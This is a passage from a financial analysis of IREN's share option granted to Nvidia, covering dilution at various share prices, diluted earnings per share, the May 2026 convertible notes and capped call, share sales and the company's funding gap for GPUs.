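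(30 ÷ 430) × (1 − 70 ÷ *S*).

| Share price before exercise | Value per share afterwards | Loss per share | Total loss to other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $70.00 | None | None |
| $80 | $79.30 | 0.9% | $279m |
| $100 | $97.91 | 2.1% | $837m |
| $140 | $135.12 | 3.5% | $1.95bn |
| $200 | $190.93 | 4.5% | $3.63bn |

The loss approaches 7% only at extremely high share prices, at which IREN's shareholders would also have done well. Someone who bought at $12.14 in November 2026 and held until the shares reached $97.91 would have made eight times their money.

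How Nvidia pays would affect its ownership stake far more than the value other shareholders lose. In a cashless exercise at $100, IREN would issue 9 million shares and receive no cash. Nvidia would own 2.2% of the company from those shares instead of 7%, but each share would be worth $40,000 million ÷ 409 million, or $97.80, almost the same as after a cash exercise. Shareholders who care about votes should prefer the cashless exercise to a cash one, which would suit those who want IREN to have money for GPUs.

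### Why the option is missing from earnings per share

Companies report diluted earnings per share, which is supposed to show the effect of shares they may have to issue later. For options, American accounting rules use the *treasury stock method*. The company assumes that the holder exercises the option and that the company spends the proceeds buying back its own shares at the average market price for the period.

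At $100, IREN would issue 30 million shares and receive $2.1 billion, enough to buy back 21 million. The method therefore adds

30 million − ($2,100 million ÷ $100) = 9 million shares.

At $140 it adds 15 million, and at $70 or less it adds none.

Suppose IREN earned $1 billion in a year when its shares averaged $100 and the option had fully vested. Its basic earnings would be $2.50 a share, and its diluted earnings would be about $2.44 a share ($1 billion ÷ 409 million shares).

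When a company has a loss, adding shares makes the loss per share smaller. Adding 9 million shares to the September quarter's count would have cut IREN's loss from $0.66 a share to about $0.65. The rules require companies to leave out any shares that would reduce the loss per share. IREN's shares were also well below $70, so the method would have added no shares even if the company had made a profit.

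The vesting condition further reduces the number of shares the option adds to IREN's diluted share count. When shares depend on a milestone, companies generally count only those that would be due if the milestone period ended on the reporting date. With about 40,000 GPUs in service and proportional vesting, IREN would start from 2 million shares instead of 30 million. Even at a share price of $100, the option would add only 600,000 shares to the diluted count. It could have almost no effect on IREN's earnings per share until late in its life.

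### Other sources of new shares

IREN has an at-the-market programme, which lets it sell up to $6 billion of new shares gradually at the current market price. Raising the full $6 billion would take about 105 million shares at $57 each, or about 494 million at $12.14.

IREN received $2.112 billion from issuing ordinary shares in the June quarter alone, almost certainly through ordinary sales to investors other than Nvidia. The sum is close to the $2.1 billion Nvidia would pay to exercise its full option, which dates from the same quarter, but very little of the option could have vested by then, and Nvidia had no reason to exercise so early. At prices between $48 and $62, $2.112 billion corresponds to 34 million to 44 million shares, which fits the rise in Google's count of IREN's shares.

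If all of them came from the at-the-market programme, and IREN has sold nothing since, $3.9 billion of it remains. The average share count for the September quarter suggests that IREN sold few shares over the summer. At $12.14, the remaining $3.9 billion would take about 320 million shares. That is a theoretical upper limit and an unlikely outcome, because all of IREN's existing shares were worth only about $4.9 billion at that price, and trying to sell nearly as much again would drive the price down.

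| Source | Possible new shares | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's option | Up to 30m | Everything vests and Nvidia pays in cash |
| Convertible notes of May 2026 | 41m, or 54m at most | Holders convert and IREN pays in shares |
| Other notes issued in the year to June 2026 | 44m–66m | $3.3bn at conversion prices of $50–$75 |
| Rest of the at-the-market programme | Up to 320m | $3.9bn left, sold at $12.14 |
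| Pay for staff and executives | 4m–21m a year | Shares granted at $50 or at $12.14 |

The range for pay is rough because the accounts give its cost but not the number of shares. IREN recorded $205 million of share-based pay in the year to June 2026, nearly five times the previous year's figure. According to 金融界, the September quarter added $63 million. At $50 a share, $205 million corresponds to about 4 million shares. If IREN kept granting awards at the September quarter's rate, with its shares at $12.14, it would need about 21 million shares a year, which over two years would exceed the 30 million in Nvidia's option.

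The purchase of Mirantis, the cloud-software company, probably matters less, because any shares IREN may have given its owners were likely far fewer than the 30 million the option covers. IREN spent $92.5 million in cash on acquired companies in the June quarter. Goodwill and other intangible assets on its June balance sheet came to only $354 million, while 30 million IREN shares were worth around $1.5 billion in May.

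### The May 2026 convertible notes

The option is most comparable to the convertible notes that IREN priced on 11 May, four days after announcing the Nvidia deal. Convertible notes are debt that holders may exchange for shares at a set conversion price. IREN reported in its 14 May filing that it had issued $3.0 billion of the notes, including $400 million that the banks handling the sale had an option to add. The notes pay 1.00% interest and fall due on 1 December 2033.

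The conversion price is about $73.07, only $3 above Nvidia's exercise price. Each $1,000 of notes converts into 13.6848 shares, so the whole issue converts into

3,000,000 × 13.6848 ≈ 41.05 million shares.

Certain events, such as some takeovers, can raise the total to 54.4 million. IREN can also pay the holders in cash or a mix of cash and shares.

IREN paid seven banks $201.3 million for a hedge called a *capped call*, which partly protects it against the cost of conversion. The banks owe IREN more money as its share price rises above the conversion price, until the share price reaches a cap of $110.30, exactly twice the market price on 11 May. The banks will pay in cash unless certain conditions are met, so if IREN gives noteholders shares, it would have to use that cash to buy shares back to reduce the share count.

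IREN has announced no such hedge for Nvidia's option, and this changes which of the two costs shareholders more. The table assumes the option has fully vested and the hedge starts paying at $73.07, the usual arrangement.

| Share price when holders exercise or convert | Nvidia's gain on the option | Noteholders' gain on conversion | Hedge payment to IREN | Net cost of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
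| $70 | None | None | None | None |
| $100 | $0.90bn | $1.11bn | $1.11bn | None |
| $140 | $2.10bn | $2.75bn | $1.53bn | $1.22bn |
| $220 | $4.50bn | $6.03bn | $1.53bn | $4.50bn |

The gains are before dilution, and the table excludes the $201.3 million cost of the hedge. The notes could create over a third more shares than the option, but the option would cost IREN's shareholders more at any share price between $70 and about $220.

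The noteholders also gave up interest in exchange for their right to buy shares. IREN would have had to pay much more than 1% on ordinary debt. Judging by the 9.0% it later paid on a loan for GPUs, they gave up about $240 million of interest a year. Over seven and a half years, that is worth roughly $1.3 billion today, or $31 for each of the 41 million shares. An unsecured lender might have demanded more than 9%, which would raise the estimate.

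The noteholders' right lasts longer than Nvidia's and doesn't depend on GPUs, so the same price would be too high for Nvidia's option. But professional investors bought the notes in the same week, which suggests that a right to buy IREN shares in the low $70s was worth a lot of money.

If IREN's shares stay low, the notes are riskier for the company than the option. The option would lapse, but the noteholders wouldn't convert, so IREN would have to repay them $3.0 billion in 2033.

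In the year to June 2026, IREN paid about $1.6 billion to get holders of some of its 2029 and 2030 convertible notes to convert early. Its entire long-term debt had been $963 million a year before. The payment was large because IREN's share price had risen, which made the holders' right to shares worth far more than the money they had lent.

### Raising the same money at the November price

To raise $2.1 billion at $12.14 a share, IREN would have to sell

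$2,100 million ÷ $12.14 ≈ 173 million shares.

That is nearly six times as many as under the option.

| Price per share | New shares needed for $2.1bn | Increase on 400m shares |
|---|---|---|
| $70 (the option) | 30m | 7.5% |
| $56.85 (close on 7 May) | 37m | 9% |
| $19.34 (10 November) | 109m | 27% |
| $12.14 (20 November) | 173m | 43% |

After a sale at $12.14, the existing shareholders would own about 70% of the company. By the simple arithmetic they would lose no value, because IREN would receive the market price for every share. They would lose if the market price was too low. Suppose that IREN was really worth $25 a share. After the sale, each share would be worth

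(400 × $25 + $2,100) ÷ 573 ≈ $21.12,

a loss of almost 16%. That is several times the loss from the option at any price in the table above. A shareholder who thinks the November price was absurdly low should worry much more about IREN selling shares than about Nvidia's option.

### How IREN pays for its GPUs

IREN has raised about $19 billion in the past 12 months, according to 金融界. The option could bring in at most 11% of that amount. To buy GPUs, IREN relies mainly on customer prepayments and loans backed by customer contracts.

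A prepayment is money that a customer pays before its service starts, and IREN can use it to buy the machines. IREN issues no new shares in return and usually pays no interest. But it collects less cash later, because the customer has already paid part of its rent. In August, IREN said that recent customers had agreed to prepay 45–55% of the cost of their GPUs. IREN's deferred revenue, which is mostly money received for services it has yet to provide, rose by $1.7 billion in the June quarter.

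*What IREN (IREN) Said on Its Q1 Earnings Call* (Bannon, 2026) reports that IREN has signed a five-year contract since the end of September with a prepayment of about 90%. The prepayment is better for IREN's cash position than an option that Nvidia may never exercise.

Loans cover much of the rest. IREN borrowed $3.6 billion for the Microsoft contract at an average rate of 6.0%, before fees. That loan and Microsoft's prepayments pay for 96% of the cost of the GPUs and related equipment. The lenders are relying largely on Microsoft to keep paying, and Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating.

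IREN paid more to borrow when its customers had weaker credit. The investment firms Blue Owl and PIMCO led a $2.4 billion financing, at a fixed 9.0%, that covers 90% of the cost of GPUs at Mackenzie, British Columbia. If fully drawn, it would cost $216 million a year in interest, the same as the Microsoft loan, which is 50% larger.

| Source | Amount | What it costs IREN |
|---|---|---|
| Loan for the Microsoft contract | $3.6bn | 6.0% interest |
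| Blue Owl and PIMCO financing | $2.4bn | 9.0% interest |
| May 2026 convertible notes | $3.0bn | 1.00% interest and a right to shares at $73.07 |
| Shares sold in the year to June 2026 | $4.7bn | Immediate dilution |
| Nvidia's option | Up to $2.1bn | Dilution, probably only if the shares pass $70 |

The option is the only source in the table that has not yet provided any known cash.

### The funding gap

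According to Bannon, in November IREN still had to find $6 billion, because it planned to spend about $15 billion in the nine months to June 2027 and had about $9 billion of cash and undrawn commitments.

The $9 billion includes money IREN can't use freely. At the end of September it had $5.8 billion in cash, but $2.3 billion of that was restricted, mainly for GPU purchases under existing loans. Its debt was $10.2 billion, up from about $7.6 billion in June. That increase of about $2.6 billion in one quarter is more than the $2.1 billion IREN would receive if Nvidia exercised the whole option.

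Full exercise would bring in $2.1 billion, or 35% of the $6 billion gap. At the September quarter's rate of spending, that would last five or six weeks. If vesting is proportional, the part vested by the end of September would bring in only about $140 million, or just over 2% of the gap, even with the share price above $70.

Raising the money in the stock market would also be difficult. At $12.14 a share, IREN's market value was smaller than the funding gap, so the company would have had to more than double its share count to fill the gap with new shares alone.

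Management listed $12 billion to $15 billion of possible funding, excluding new convertible notes or shares. The sources include loans against data centres, GPU loans, prepayments and "corporate-level initiatives". Half of this would be enough to close the gap, which is reassuring, but the list is of possible sources rather than signed agreements.

It also depends partly on spending that IREN has yet to do. According to 金融界, management based the range on $10 billion of data centres and $6 billion of GPUs that no lender has a claim on, along with cash from customer contracts. IREN had only $6 billion of such data centres in September, and the $10 billion is its forecast for June 2027. Borrowing $12 billion to $15 billion against $16 billion of assets would require lenders to advance 75% to 94% of the assets' value, unless the customer contracts supported much of the loans. Lenders have lent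 that share against GPUs with a signed customer, but it would be more surprising for a data centre without one.

IREN can partly control the gap by building more slowly. It has already spread the installation of air-cooled GPUs at Childress across 2027 instead of concentrating it early in the year. Daniel Roberts told investors that the company would not "grow at all costs". Building more slowly probably protects shareholders from the worst share sales, but it delays revenue.

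Analysts did not expect Nvidia's money to arrive soon either. Moadel lists three share price targets from the days after the results, all below $70: $30 from Goldman Sachs, $47 from Cantor Fitzgerald and $55 from JPMorgan. The shares fell much further in the following two weeks. Such targets usually look only about a year ahead, so they don't rule out Nvidia exercising the option by 2031.

### Whether Nvidia's involvement helped IREN borrow

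IREN sold $3.0 billion of convertible notes within a week of the Nvidia deal, and by August it had also announced $2.8 billion of new GPU loans for customers without an investment-grade rating. Most of the evidence shows only that this financing followed the deal, not that the deal helped IREN raise it.

The Microsoft loan is the clearest evidence against crediting the Nvidia deal for IREN's borrowing. IREN (2026) announced in its results filing of 5 February that it had secured the $3.6 billion loan, three months before it gave Nvidia the option. 金融界 counts $6.5 billion of GPU financing "since May", which seems to include this loan. That date may be correct for when IREN completed the borrowing, but counting the loan makes the effect of the Nvidia deal look larger than it could have been.

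The option's effect on the convertible notes is harder to judge. Investors may well have found IREN more attractive with Nvidia as a customer and possible shareholder. But IREN had already raised $3.3 billion from convertible notes earlier in the same financial year, without the option. Its shares were at $55.15 on the day it priced the May notes, slightly below their close before the Nvidia announcement, so the deal didn't help by raising the share price that the banks used to set the conversion terms. On 7 May itself, Roberts told analysts that capital markets were open and had been "very supportive of our plan", according to IREN's transcript.

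Blue Owl and PIMCO lent for the Mackenzie site, not for the computing that Nvidia is renting at Childress. Nvidia's interest in IREN might have made them more comfortable lending, or they might have considered only the customer contracts and the resale value of the GPUs. The 9.0% rate doesn't show which, because nobody knows what they would have charged without Nvidia's interest.

Nvidia's rental contract is more likely than the option to help IREN raise debt. IREN wants to use that contract, and another with a leading AI lab, to support borrowing for its air-cooled GPUs at Childress. The $3.4 billion of rent, before running costs, is about twice the $1.6 billion price of the Dell machines for the contract. Nvidia also has a strong credit rating, and its contract makes up 17% of IREN's $20.3 billion of contracted future revenue. Lenders can count on the rent, unlike the option money, as long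 as IREN delivers the service.

If IREN can get a Childress loan at close to 6% instead of 9%, Nvidia's credit is probably part of the reason, and IREN would save about $48 million a year on $1.6 billion. In early November, however, IREN was still describing that loan as a priority for the coming months. The option had been in place for half a year by then, and IREN had still cut its spending plans because of the cost and availability of capital.
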